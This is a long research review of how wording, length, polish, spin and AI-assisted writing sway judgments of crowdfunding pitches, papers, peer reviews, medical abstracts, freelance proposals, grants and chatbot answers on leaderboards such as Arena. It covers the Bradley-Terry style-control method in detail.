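A crowdfunding pitch earned more trust when it used fewer long words. Wang (2020), in *Do Big Words Make a Big Difference?*, wrote two versions of an invented pitch for an electric steam iron. Words of more than six letters made up about 49% of one version and 39% of the other. Each of 122 online workers read one version. On a seven-point scale, the simpler pitch scored 3.56 for trust and the harder one 2.75. The simpler pitch also scored higher for credibility, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.056). Fluency theory predicts these results, although a single invented pitch cannot show how general the effect is. Among 1,151 real campaigns that offered investors shares in a company,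 those with more long words in their introductions also raised less money.

On August 29, 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to state whether and how they had used AI in a project. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, treated this change as a natural experiment and compared 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after it. They identified AI-related projects by keywords such as "machine learning" and "ChatGPT", then measured how much further funding fell for these projects than for the others, which had nothing new to disclose.

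AI-related projects raised 39.8% less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as other projects (a difference of −0.507 in the logarithm of money raised). The number of backers fell by 23.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, which makes the comparison more credible, but anything else that turned backers against AI projects in the same months would look the same in these data.

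The 39.8% figure applies to projects that mentioned AI, many of which made no disclosure. The keywords picked out about 5,300 projects over the two years, while only 1,220 disclosed using AI after the rule took effect. Wang and Liang also matched those 1,220 with similar projects that made no disclosure, and matched both groups with similar earlier projects. In that comparison, funds fell by about 63% and backers by about 47%.

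Even if the rule caused the whole drop, most of it would not be a presentation effect, because disclosure tells backers something about the product itself, such as that software drew the pictures in a children's book. To study wording, Wang and Liang had to compare projects that all disclosed AI use but in different ways. They ran four online experiments with American participants, using disclosures from real Kickstarter projects. In each experiment, they had ChatGPT rewrite the text to reverse one feature while changing the rest as little as possible.

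The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, first for the version with less of the feature and then for the version with more. "Suspicion" is the belief that the creator was exaggerating what AI contributed, a practice Wang and Liang call AI washing.

| Feature increased | Willingness to pledge | Creator's competence | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of work done by AI | 4.6 → 1.9 | 5.8 → 2.6 | 2.5 → 3.0 |
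| Explicit explanation | 3.2 → 4.8 | 3.8 → 5.8 | 2.9 → 2.1 |
| Authentic, personal wording | 2.7 → 4.3 | 3.7 → 5.1 | 3.8 → 2.4 |
| Very positive tone | 4.6 → 3.2 | 5.4 → 3.6 | 2.3 → 5.5 |

The amount of work done by AI, which is a matter of substance, changed willingness to pledge the most. Explicitness is also partly substance, because a disclosure that explains exactly what the software did gives the reader more facts. A personal account of the work may likewise contain facts that an impersonal one leaves out. The change in tone is closest to a pure presentation effect, and it backfired. Readers of the very enthusiastic version thought the creator was exaggerating, and more suspicious readers tended to see the creator as less competent.

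These differences are more than ten times as large as the effect of padding in the product experiments, and the design probably inflated them. Participants judged whether the disclosure showed the feature before saying whether they would pledge. Someone who has just answered a question about excessive enthusiasm is more likely to hold it against the creator. Wang and Liang also excluded 52 of the 318 participants for not recognising whether the version they read was high or low in the feature, but report very similar results with those people included. None of the experiments had a version without a disclosure, so they cannot show whether good wording would make up for the loss of support from disclosing.

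The Kickstarter records are at least consistent on tone. Wang and Liang accounted for the type of AI use and other project features, and found that after the rule took effect, projects whose disclosures were more positive than the median raised about 46% less than those with less positive disclosures. Tone may not have caused this difference, because creators with weaker projects may have written more enthusiastically.

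### Readers who know the field

If presentation mainly sways people who cannot judge the substance, experts should be harder to sway. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) tested this with 30 draft papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom were not native English speakers. Two professional editors spent about six hours on each paper, concentrating on the title, abstract and introduction. One editor improved the structure, then the other polished the sentences. The students checked that the edits had not changed their meaning.

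Thirty economists each judged five original and five edited papers, without knowing that some had been edited. They rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, or 0.2 standard deviations. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept an edited paper for a general economics conference (about 67%, compared with 59% for the originals), and they rated its chance of being published in a good journal 4.1 percentage points higher. They seemed less likely to reject an edited paper without sending it to reviewers, but this difference could have been due to chance.

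The gain was larger for papers that were originally poorly written. Their chance of conference acceptance rose by 11 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the better-written papers. Feld and colleagues conclude that editing is particularly useful for weak writers, which is plausible, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in the economists' judgments. It was clear only in the ratings of 18 writing professionals, who judged writing quality separately.

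The economists spent a median of only four and a half minutes on each paper, which is realistic for screening conference submissions but far less than a journal reviewer would take. Because the editors made sure that each abstract contained the research question, the method and the main findings, a hurried reader could take in more of the substance from the edited version. An economist who gave a higher score because the finding was easier to locate might well stand by that score, and in that case the presentation would not have contaminated the preference. Feld and colleagues regard writing as part of a paper's quality.

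*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of padding on reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers lengthened ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions as text. The 458 readers had reviewed other papers for the conference or supervised its reviewers. Each read either the original or the padded version of a review and could check it against the paper.

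The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average and the originals 3.73. If one reader scored the padded version and another scored the original, the padded version would score higher 64% of the time, with ties split evenly. Padding raised supervisors' scores by 0.39 points and ordinary reviewers' by 0.58, but Goldberg and colleagues consider the two effects similar. The strongest effect was on ratings of whether the review covered everything it should, which rose by 0.83 points on a five-point scale, apparently because readers took length as a sign that nothing was missing.

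The readers were scoring reviews rather than proposals, and they knew their scores would have no consequences, so they may have checked less carefully than they would have for a real award. But they knew the field and had what they needed to judge a review properly, and they still gave higher scores to reviews with filler.

#### Spin in medical research

Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, studied how doctors' reading of cancer trial reports is affected by spin, which is writing that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the results show. They chose published abstracts whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusion still presented the treatment favorably, and rewrote them without the spin. Half of the 300 clinicians read an original abstract and half read a rewritten one.

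Clinicians who read an abstract with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 and were more interested in reading the full article, but they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous. They may have noticed something wrong with the abstract without fully correcting for it when they judged the treatment. A misleading conclusion also changes the content of an abstract as well as its style, because it adds a claim that the results do not support.

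A larger trial in Japan suggests that doctors can resist such claims. In *Influence of Overstated Abstract Conclusions on Clinicians*, researchers gave 622 primary care physicians abstracts with or without overstated conclusions. The overstatements did not clearly change how the doctors rated the treatment, and they made the conclusions seem less valid. These abstracts reported the main results plainly, so the doctors could compare the conclusion with the numbers.

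Spin had a larger effect in health news. *Three Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating the Impact of Spin* used news stories about medical studies, with 300 participants in each trial. For stories about studies done before human testing, spin raised the average rating of a treatment's likely benefit from 5.8 to 7.5 out of 10. The increase was about the same for stories about early human trials. Only two of the 35 reports covered by the systematic review *'Spin' in Published Biomedical Literature* had examined spin's effect on readers.

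### Size and direction of the effects

The experiments used different scales. To make their effects easier to compare, the last column of the table gives them in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. These figures are approximate, and most come from converting the published test results.

| Experiment | Readers | Change in the text | Judgment | Effect in standard deviations |
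|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feld and colleagues | Economists | Professional editing | Quality of the paper | +0.2 |
| Boutron and colleagues | Clinicians | Spin | Benefit of the treatment | +0.25 |
| Goldberg and colleagues | Machine learning researchers | Padding | Quality of the review | +0.5 |
| *Three Randomized Controlled Trials* | Readers of health news | Spin | Benefit of the treatment | +0.7 |
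| Wang | Online workers | Longer words | Trust in the venture | −0.5 |

Filler changed the machine learning researchers' judgments more than six hours of professional editing changed the economists'. But the filler nearly tripled the length of the reviews, while the editors concentrated on the opening pages of papers that the economists only skimmed, so the comparison doesn't show that researchers value padding more than clarity. It does show that expertise doesn't guarantee a small effect. Clinicians were swayed less than readers of health news, which fits the idea that knowledge helps, but the abstracts and news stories described different studies, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

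The effect of wording can depend on what people are asked to judge. Spin made a treatment look better but the trial behind it look worse. Added words made product ideas seem more creative without making people more willing to buy them, unless the words also described new uses or features. Difficult wording lowered trust in the steam iron venture but probably made ideas in the product experiments seem slightly more creative. A rater who gives one overall score has to combine such reactions, so the same padding could raise or lower that score depending on whether the rater cares more about originality or ease of use.

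Feld and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment with the opposite result. Armstrong changed how readable the conclusions of four management papers were, and experts thought less of the more readable versions, perhaps because they associated difficult prose with serious research. Feld and colleagues note that Armstrong used far fewer papers than they did, changed only one section and was not a professional editor. They also suggest that academics have come to value plain language more since then. Their own experiment is better evidence about present-day economists, but it does not rule out that difficult prose still impresses academics in other fields.

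Enthusiasm has the least predictable effect. It hurt Kickstarter creators who were explaining their use of AI, yet successful grant applications contained more promotional adjectives than rejected ones. The grant evidence is observational, so the adjectives may not have helped. Even if they did, readers who already suspect exaggeration could react badly to wording that grant reviewers would accept as normal.

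None of these experiments gave grant reviewers a real application in two versions. Peng and colleagues replaced the promotional words in funding applications, but only software judged the result. The cancer trial comes closest because its participants included reviewers of French national grants, but they read short abstracts of finished studies. A grant reviewer reads a much longer document and may have to defend the score to a panel. The panel's discussion could correct one reviewer's bias toward polished prose, or spread it if that reviewer is the panel's most persuasive member.

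## Whether good presentation predicts good projects

The rewording experiments show that people can score the same proposal higher when someone has polished it or merely made it longer. A backer could still defend paying attention to the writing, because founders normally write their own pitches. If careful founders tend to write careful pitches, a backer who prefers such pitches will choose better projects than one who ignores the writing.

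### Polish as evidence

This defence rests on a theory of signalling that the economist Michael Spence published in 1973. Galdin and Silbert (2025) apply it to job applications in *Making Talk Cheap*. The theory mainly requires that the signal be easier for able people to produce than for others. Anyone could improve their chances by putting in more effort, but only able people find it worthwhile. Suppose a pitch video takes a prepared founder two days, because the prototype already works, and an unprepared founder ten. If a video is worth five days' work to each of them, only the prepared founder will make one. Backers can then treat the video as a sign of preparation even if they learn nothing from watching it.

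On this view, a positive d in a rewording experiment doesn't prove that people judge badly. A backer who treats polish as evidence of quality will score the polished version higher, even though the researchers have broken the link between the two. Whether this habit leads to worse choices outside the experiment depends on r, which measures how closely presentation follows quality when founders write their own proposals.

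Mollick (2013), in *The dynamics of crowdfunding*, looked for signs of preparation in 22,651 Kickstarter projects that sought at least $5,000. Of these, 86% had a video, 17% posted an update within three days of launch, and 2% contained one of the hundred most common misspellings. Mollick accounted for funding goal, category, campaign length, the founder's number of Facebook friends and whether Kickstarter had featured the project. The odds of reaching the goal were about 4.3 times as high for projects with a video and 2.7 times as high for those with an early update. Projects with a misspelling had 62% lower odds. An otherwise average project was about 26 percentage points less likely to succeed without a video and 13 points less likely with a misspelling.

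Mollick argues that spell-checkers are so common that a misspelling suggests the founder skipped basic proofreading. Such a founder may also not have asked a factory for a price. Mollick concludes that backers are at least partly assessing a project's chances rationally. But while the figures show that backers favoured founders who looked prepared, they don't show whether those founders had better projects. Backers can also learn about the project itself from a video, for example by seeing the prototype work.

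### How much polish could be worth

In an invented example, 20 of 100 projects are good, and polish appears on 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. A polished project then has a 37% chance of being good, compared with 20% for projects overall. If AI writing tools raise the rates of polish to 90% and 85%, that chance falls to 21%, and polish is almost useless as a cue.

| | Polished good projects | Polished bad projects | Chance that a polished project is good | Chance that an unpolished project is good |
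|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 14 / 38 = 37% | 6 / 62 = 10% |
| With AI tools | 18 of 20 | 68 of 80 | 18 / 86 = 21% | 2 / 14 = 14% |

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results:

odds that a polished project is good = odds that any project is good × (share of good projects with polish / share of bad projects with polish).

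The odds that any project is good are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Before AI tools, a polished pitch raises those odds by a factor of 70/30, or 2.33, to 0.58, which is a probability of 37%. With AI tools, the factor is only 90/85, or 1.06, and the probability is 21%, barely above the 20% from picking at random. How much backers can learn from polish depends on this ratio, not on how well the average project is written. Even if every pitch written with AI tools read better than every pitch from before, backers would know less about which projects were good.

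Even before AI tools, 24 of the 38 polished projects are bad, so polish would be a sensible way to decide which pitches to read first but a poor reason to fund one. With AI tools, backers who don't notice that the rates have changed would expect 37% of the 86 polished projects to be good, or about 32, when only 18 are.

### Comparing judgments with outcomes

To judge whether crowds choose well, Mollick's data on what happened to funded projects is useful. It covers 381 design and technology projects whose outcomes were clear. Only 14 had issued refunds or stopped responding to backers, which suggests that backers rarely fell for outright fraud. But about a quarter delivered on time, and a third had still not delivered when Mollick checked. Projects that raised ten times their goal were about half as likely to have delivered by any given date as projects that just reached theirs.

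Lateness isn't a good measure of quality, because a popular gadget has to be made and shipped in much larger numbers than its founder planned. Mollick's analysis of delays covered the funding goal, the amount raised, the number of backers and the type of project. It did not include videos, updates or spelling, so it doesn't show whether founders with well-prepared pitches also delivered sooner.

Sales give a better test of product ideas. Kornish and Ulrich (2014), in *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, used products from Quirky, the invention community that also supplied some of Kornish and Jones's ideas. Bettencourt (2017), in *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?*, reports that the research covered 160 products in Quirky's online store. Kornish and Ulrich showed the inventors' original descriptions to people who didn't know the products. Consumers said how likely they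 would be to buy each product, and specialists in marketing and product development estimated how many units it would sell.

Ideas that consumers rated one standard deviation higher sold at a rate about 50% higher. The consumers predicted sales better than the specialists did, and a panel of 20 was enough for reliable predictions. This is fairly strong evidence that people can recognise something valuable in a short, rough description. Sales are a fair check on the ratings because Quirky's community developed the ideas into finished products, so an inventor's original wording probably had little direct influence on shoppers.

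The result shows that presentation did not obscure what mattered to buyers, but not that longer or more polished descriptions belonged to better products. Kornish and Ulrich asked consumers about buying, a judgment that padding did not change in Kornish and Jones's experiments. Padding did raise ratings of creativity, so those ratings might have predicted sales less well. Quirky had already selected all 160 products from the more than 100 ideas that members submitted each week, so the data cannot show how well consumers would have spotted the worst ideas.

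*Wisdom or Madness?* (Mollick and Nanda, 2016) compared the decisions of Kickstarter's backers with the judgments of 30 experts on 120 proposed theatre projects. Backers and experts agreed to a significant extent, even in theatre, a harder case because one might expect experts and the public to want different plays. When they disagreed, the crowd was far more likely to have funded a project that the experts would have turned down than the reverse.

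Mollick and Nanda found no difference in measurable results or quality between the projects that only the crowd liked and those that both groups had chosen. If slick campaigns had tricked the crowd, the projects that only it liked should have turned out worse. Mollick and Nanda suggest that the crowd can rescue good projects that a panel of experts would miss.

They also write of an "art" of raising money from crowds, which implies that success depends partly on how well the founder runs the campaign. But the skill that brings in the money may also improve the project's outcome. For example, a theatre company that can persuade strangers to pledge can probably persuade them to buy tickets too. The comparison also covers only 120 projects, divided by who liked them and whether they went ahead, so it could easily miss a moderate difference in quality.

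### When writing became cheap

Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where they could observe a written signal before and after AI tools became common. To apply, a worker sends a short proposal and a price to an employer, nearly always one they have never worked for. The sample covers about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Each job had a budget of $30 to $250.

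Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score every proposal from before ChatGPT's release, and a large part of the later ones, on nine questions. Five were about whether the worker had read the job post and tailored the proposal to it. The other four were about general qualities, such as clear English, a professional tone and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but workers who had pasted nearly the same text into another application got no points for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert estimated effort from the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

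In that earlier period, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as a price cut of about $26. Galdin and Silbert found that proposals scored higher when workers spent more time on them, even among proposals by the same person. Workers who spent more time were also more likely to complete the job successfully. Employers therefore had reason to favor higher-scoring proposals.

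Employers rewarded tailoring, but Galdin and Silbert found no clear sign that they would pay more for general qualities such as elegance. A worker can paste one elegant paragraph into a hundred applications with almost no extra effort per job, while tailoring used to require reading each job post. This suggests a limit to how far polish can be defended as a sign of quality on crowdfunding pages and in grant applications. The most informative features are probably those that a founder could not have prepared without working on the particular project.

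With AI tools, tailoring became easy too. By spring 2024 the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and employers valued a score one standard deviation higher as much as a price cut of about $15, down from $26. A high score no longer predicted that a hired worker would finish the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less time scored higher, perhaps because some workers submitted the AI's text unedited while others cut it down. Employers had partly adjusted, but they still seemed to be paying for tailoring that no longer predicted success, unless it went with some other quality they cared about.

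Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals conveyed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers couldn't rely on ratings and other visible facts about workers instead, because these accounted for only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Employers lost almost nothing, since wages also fell by about 5%. The simulation describes an extreme case and does not measure how AI has affected hiring so far.

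#### From weak evidence to a warning sign

In the invented example, AI makes polish nearly useless as evidence. In scientific papers, its effect may have gone further. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review). They estimated from each abstract's wording whether an AI model had helped to write it, and measured the complexity of the writing using sentence length and syllables per word.

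Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of later appearing in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers written without AI, but a lower chance among papers written with AI help. They found the same reversal for promotional language, and again in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference. Peng and colleagues linked promotional words to novelty in grant applications, but most of those applications date from before ChatGPT, so the link may not have lasted.

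Complexity could become a bad sign because weak papers have more of it than strong ones, or because reviewers dislike it. Kusumegi and colleagues favour the first explanation, that complex AI prose often hides a weak contribution. Researchers with little to report may let the tool write more of the paper. But reviewers may also have learned to recognise the style and mark it down, in which case the reversal is partly a presentation effect. We can't separate these explanations by looking at which papers were published, because the people who chose them had read the prose. The method also misses authors who heavily edited the AI's text, and they may be the most careful ones. All the papers date from before July 2024, when AI models wrote much worse than they do now.

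AI does not have to weaken a signal, however. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show mathematically that the effect depends on who gains more from the tool. Suppose AI had raised the share of projects that look polished in the invented example to 95% of good ones and only 35% of bad ones. Then 19 good and 28 bad projects would look polished, and 40% of the polished projects would be good, slightly more than before AI. This could happen if people needed to know a subject well to ask the tool the right questions and catch its mistakes.

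Cowgill and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 343 people who wrote cover letters or startup pitches. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they hadn't, and could then rewrite the texts with ChatGPT. 801 judges with experience of hiring or investing in the field estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in it. The judges knew which texts involved ChatGPT.

On average, ChatGPT made the texts better but raised the judges' errors by 4 to 9%. Experts and outsiders sounded more alike, and the judges became more willing to pay for a background check or market research. But among writers from countries where English is not the main language, ChatGPT helped experts more than outsiders, and the judges became more accurate, possibly because experts knew the English terms of their trade even if their general English was weak. The overall loss of accuracy is modest compared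 with the collapse in the invented example, but ChatGPT in 2023 was a much weaker writer than current models.

Better prose may not even raise more money. Xiang and Ye (2025), in *Impact of Introducing an AI Writing Assistant in Charitable Crowdfunding*, studied a leading crowdfunding platform that gave fundraisers an AI tool to improve their project descriptions, and found that introducing it lowered the results of charitable campaigns. They explain this with language expectancy theory, which holds that people expect a certain kind of language from a certain kind of speaker and react badly when they get something else. Donors to a sick neighbour, for example, may expect the neighbour's own words. Donors may also have been unable to tell which appeals were sincere, and so have given less to all of them. Unlike the loss that followed Kickstarter's disclosure rule, this one followed the introduction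 of a writing tool, not a requirement to declare its use.

### Grants written with AI

Research grants show a different pattern. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4,100 NIH and 1,600 NSF proposals from two large American universities, including rejected ones. They estimated how much of each proposal's abstract an AI model had modified. They compared proposals by the same investigator, so lasting differences in talent or style between investigators could not explain the result.

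An investigator's NIH proposals were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding when their level of AI involvement was high (the 75th percentile) than when it was low (the 25th). Qian and colleagues also used public records of about 131,000 awards from both agencies to examine the papers from grants that had started in 2023 or 2024. The same increase in AI involvement was associated with about 5% more papers from NIH grants, but with no detectable increase in papers among the 5% most cited in their field and year.

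| From low to high AI involvement | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of funding | About 4 points higher | No clear difference |
| Number of papers | About 5% higher | No clear difference |
| Highly cited papers | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The additional papers partly support the NIH reviewers' decisions. If AI had only made weak plans look better, we might expect the funded projects to produce fewer papers, and they produced slightly more. But the number of papers is a poor measure of a project's worth, and an investigator who uses AI to write a proposal can also use it to write papers faster. Citations are harder to increase that way, and they did not clearly rise, but they take years to build up and Qian and colleagues could count them only until November 2025.

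One of Qian and colleagues' checks makes it less likely that the 4 points were a reward for smoother prose. At both agencies, proposals with more AI involvement were closer in content to projects that the same agency had funded the year before. To test whether wording alone explained this, the researchers had an AI model rewrite abstracts from 2021 while keeping the scientific content the same. On average, the rewritten abstracts were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals. AI-assisted proposals therefore seem to differ in content as well as wording, and NIH's reviewers may simply have preferred the safer plans.

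Comparing proposals from the same investigator can't show whether AI led anyone to a safer plan. A scientist with one routine project and one risky project might draft the routine proposal with AI and the risky one without it. The routine proposal would then have more AI involvement, a better chance at an agency that favors feasible work, and a steady output of ordinary papers, even if AI had contributed nothing to its success. Qian and colleagues accept this possibility and describe their results as correlations. They suggest that NIH may reward incremental projects more than NSF does, which would explain the difference between the agencies, but they did not test this.

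## What large sets of votes on AI answers show

The closest equivalent of Kickstarter's records for AI answers is the votes people cast on public leaderboards. These votes are in some ways better evidence, because each one compares two answers to the same question. Each model also answers thousands of questions, some at length and some briefly, so a regression can control for which model wrote the answer. But voters see each answer as the model wrote it, and longer answers often contain more content as well as more words, so a preference for longer answers may partly be a preference for that content.

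### How Arena collects votes

Visitors to Arena can ask anything. Two models answer, and visitors see the models' names only after voting. According to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, votes cast after the names appear do not count.

Arena usually selects public models about equally often, but it selects new and leading ones more often and reweights the votes so that this does not distort the scores. Under the April 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking.

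Arena also discards some votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes, and drops conversations where visitors try to make a model reveal its identity, which removes less than 4%. Since September 2025 it has also excluded people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. These filters remove arbitrary and dishonest votes, but they keep votes from honest visitors who picked the longer answer because it looked more thorough.

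### How style control works

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, start from the ordinary Bradley-Terry regression. For every vote, the regression gets a row of numbers with one column per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, and 0 for all the others. It also gets the outcome, which is 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost. It then finds the scores that make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible. Style control adds one term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

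P(left wins) = sigmoid(score of left model − score of right model + g × style difference).

The regression estimates the coefficient g and the models' scores from the same votes. If g is positive for length, the regression attributes part of a wordy model's wins to length, and that model's score falls.

For length, the style difference starts as

(length of left answer − length of right answer) / (length of left answer + length of right answer).

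Arena measures length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Dividing the difference in length by the sum of the lengths makes it relative. A gap of 20 tokens becomes 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 20 / 60, or 0.33, between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. An answer twice as long as the other always gets 0.33. Li and colleagues then normalise the result, which usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts length on the same scale as their other features, the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists, so the coefficients can be compared.

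Suppose two invented models, Wordy and Terse, give answers that are equal in substance. Wordy's answers are twice as long as Terse's on 800 of 1,000 questions and the same length on the other 200. We assume that the length feature has a standard deviation of 0.33 and that voters slightly prefer longer answers, with g = 0.25.

| Questions | Tokens (Wordy, Terse) | Length feature | Normalised | Wordy's win rate |
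|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400, 200 | 0.33 | 1 | sigmoid(0.25) = 56% |
| 200 | 50, 50 | 0 | 0 | sigmoid(0) = 50% |
| All 1,000 | | | | 55% |

Without style control, the regression uses only the overall win rate of 55%, which puts Wordy about 35 points ahead on the usual leaderboard scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With the length term, the regression can also use the 200 questions on which the answers were equally long. Wordy won half of those, so the two models get the same score, and g = 0.25 accounts for Wordy's extra wins on the other 800. The win rate after control is therefore 50%.

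Style control would not work here without those 200 questions. If Wordy's answers had always been twice as long as Terse's, we couldn't tell from these votes whether Wordy won because of its length or because it was the better model. Style control estimates the effect of length mainly from how the difference in length between the same two models varies from question to question.

### What happened to the rankings

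LMSYS (2024), the group then behind the site, published the first results in August. They partly explained why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low, which had puzzled users. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Li and colleagues found that length was the dominant style factor and formatting was secondary. These models are long out of date, but the result showed that a leaderboard's order could depend heavily on how models wrote.

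In 2025 the site, then called LMArena, extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* The researchers counted emojis and had an AI model sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. When they added these features to the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to visitors who ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer the harsher insults. In such cases, the tone is part of the substance because the visitor asked for it. These are raw win rates, so if the cheerful models of early 2025 were better in other ways, some of their advantage would look like a preference for cheerfulness.

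### Votes in the middle of a conversation

Arena's visitors often come to test models, but Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, collected votes from people who were already using its chat application. The application occasionally showed them two anonymous answers to their latest message, one from the model they had been talking to. Most of the requests were everyday conversation, and 12.4% were about coding.

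Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) reports that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The rest were mostly ties, and without them the longer answer won roughly 77% of the time. That is a strong association, but 2,000 tokens is a very large difference, well over a thousand English words, and the figures aren't adjusted for which models wrote the longer answers.

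Scale AI then added length, formatting and loading time to its Bradley-Terry regression. The table gives some of the resulting ranks among 13 models, several of which shared a rank because their scores were too close to tell apart.

| Model | No control | Length | Formatting | Loading time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
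| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

The Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 gained from the formatting control because the connection Scale AI used to access it often returned plain text without headings or lists. Its low original rank may therefore have come partly from a technical quirk unrelated to the content of its answers. With all three controls, however, it ranked ninth again.

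More surprisingly, people preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests they associated the wait with careful thinking, but acknowledges that a factor missing from the regression could explain both the wait and the preference. For instance, models that reason before answering are slower, and some of their answers are better. Claude models with extended thinking did better than those without it in direct comparisons on difficult prompts, but not clearly on easier ones.

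### How Arena treats style in late 2026

Style control appears to have become the default for Arena's text ranking. The clearest sign is that Arena made an exception in August 2025 for its search leaderboard, where models look things up on the web. It found that style had different effects there and decided to rank those models by ordinary Bradley-Terry while it studied the matter. Arena's changelog, which runs to late October 2026, shows no later reversal of either policy. Arena also still publishes its style-controlled text ranking as data. When the user andreferretti pointed out in *Text style control is out of sync* that a 2026 Gemini model was missing from it, a staff member added the model by hand.

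Arena now uses the same technique for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two models, much as Scale AI had done. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat, even though the answers were unlabelled, possibly because an answer in a familiar style fits better into the conversation. Since May 2026, when Arena began counting these votes, its regression has included a term for each bias.

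In June 2026, Arena also opened a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out longer tasks with tools. It uses signals such as whether people download the resulting file, ask for another attempt or correct the model. These signals may depend less than votes do on how the text reads, although people can download a file because it looks good.

### What predicts choices in different datasets

Style control tests only the features that someone thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used software to find features in seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe each difference using about four of 32 possible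 features. A language model described how the two answers differed in pairs where a feature was strong. A logistic regression then estimated how each feature related to people's choices when the answers were equally long.

The table gives some of the results. The numbers are changes in the chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
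| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM, conversations about values and contested topics | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment, answers written to reflect different values | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
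| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit, votes on comments | Informal language or slang | +7 |

People in all the datasets tended to prefer direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. They disagreed on most other features. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of it. Developers often mix such datasets to train one reward model, so it is trained on contradictory preferences about tone, and no single correction for tone could be right for every dataset.

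The formatting result for Arena seems to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that formatting mattered much less than length. But Li and colleagues controlled for which model wrote each answer, while Movva and colleagues controlled only for length. If better models also used more headings, some of the 19 points would be due to the models' quality rather than the headings. A single model wrote all the answers in Community Alignment, so the 48-point penalty for paragraphs is better evidence that people wanted lists, although answers in paragraphs may also have been vaguer.

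At least some of this preference for lists is legitimate, because lists can make an answer easier to understand. One person explained their choice of a bike tour by writing that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned".

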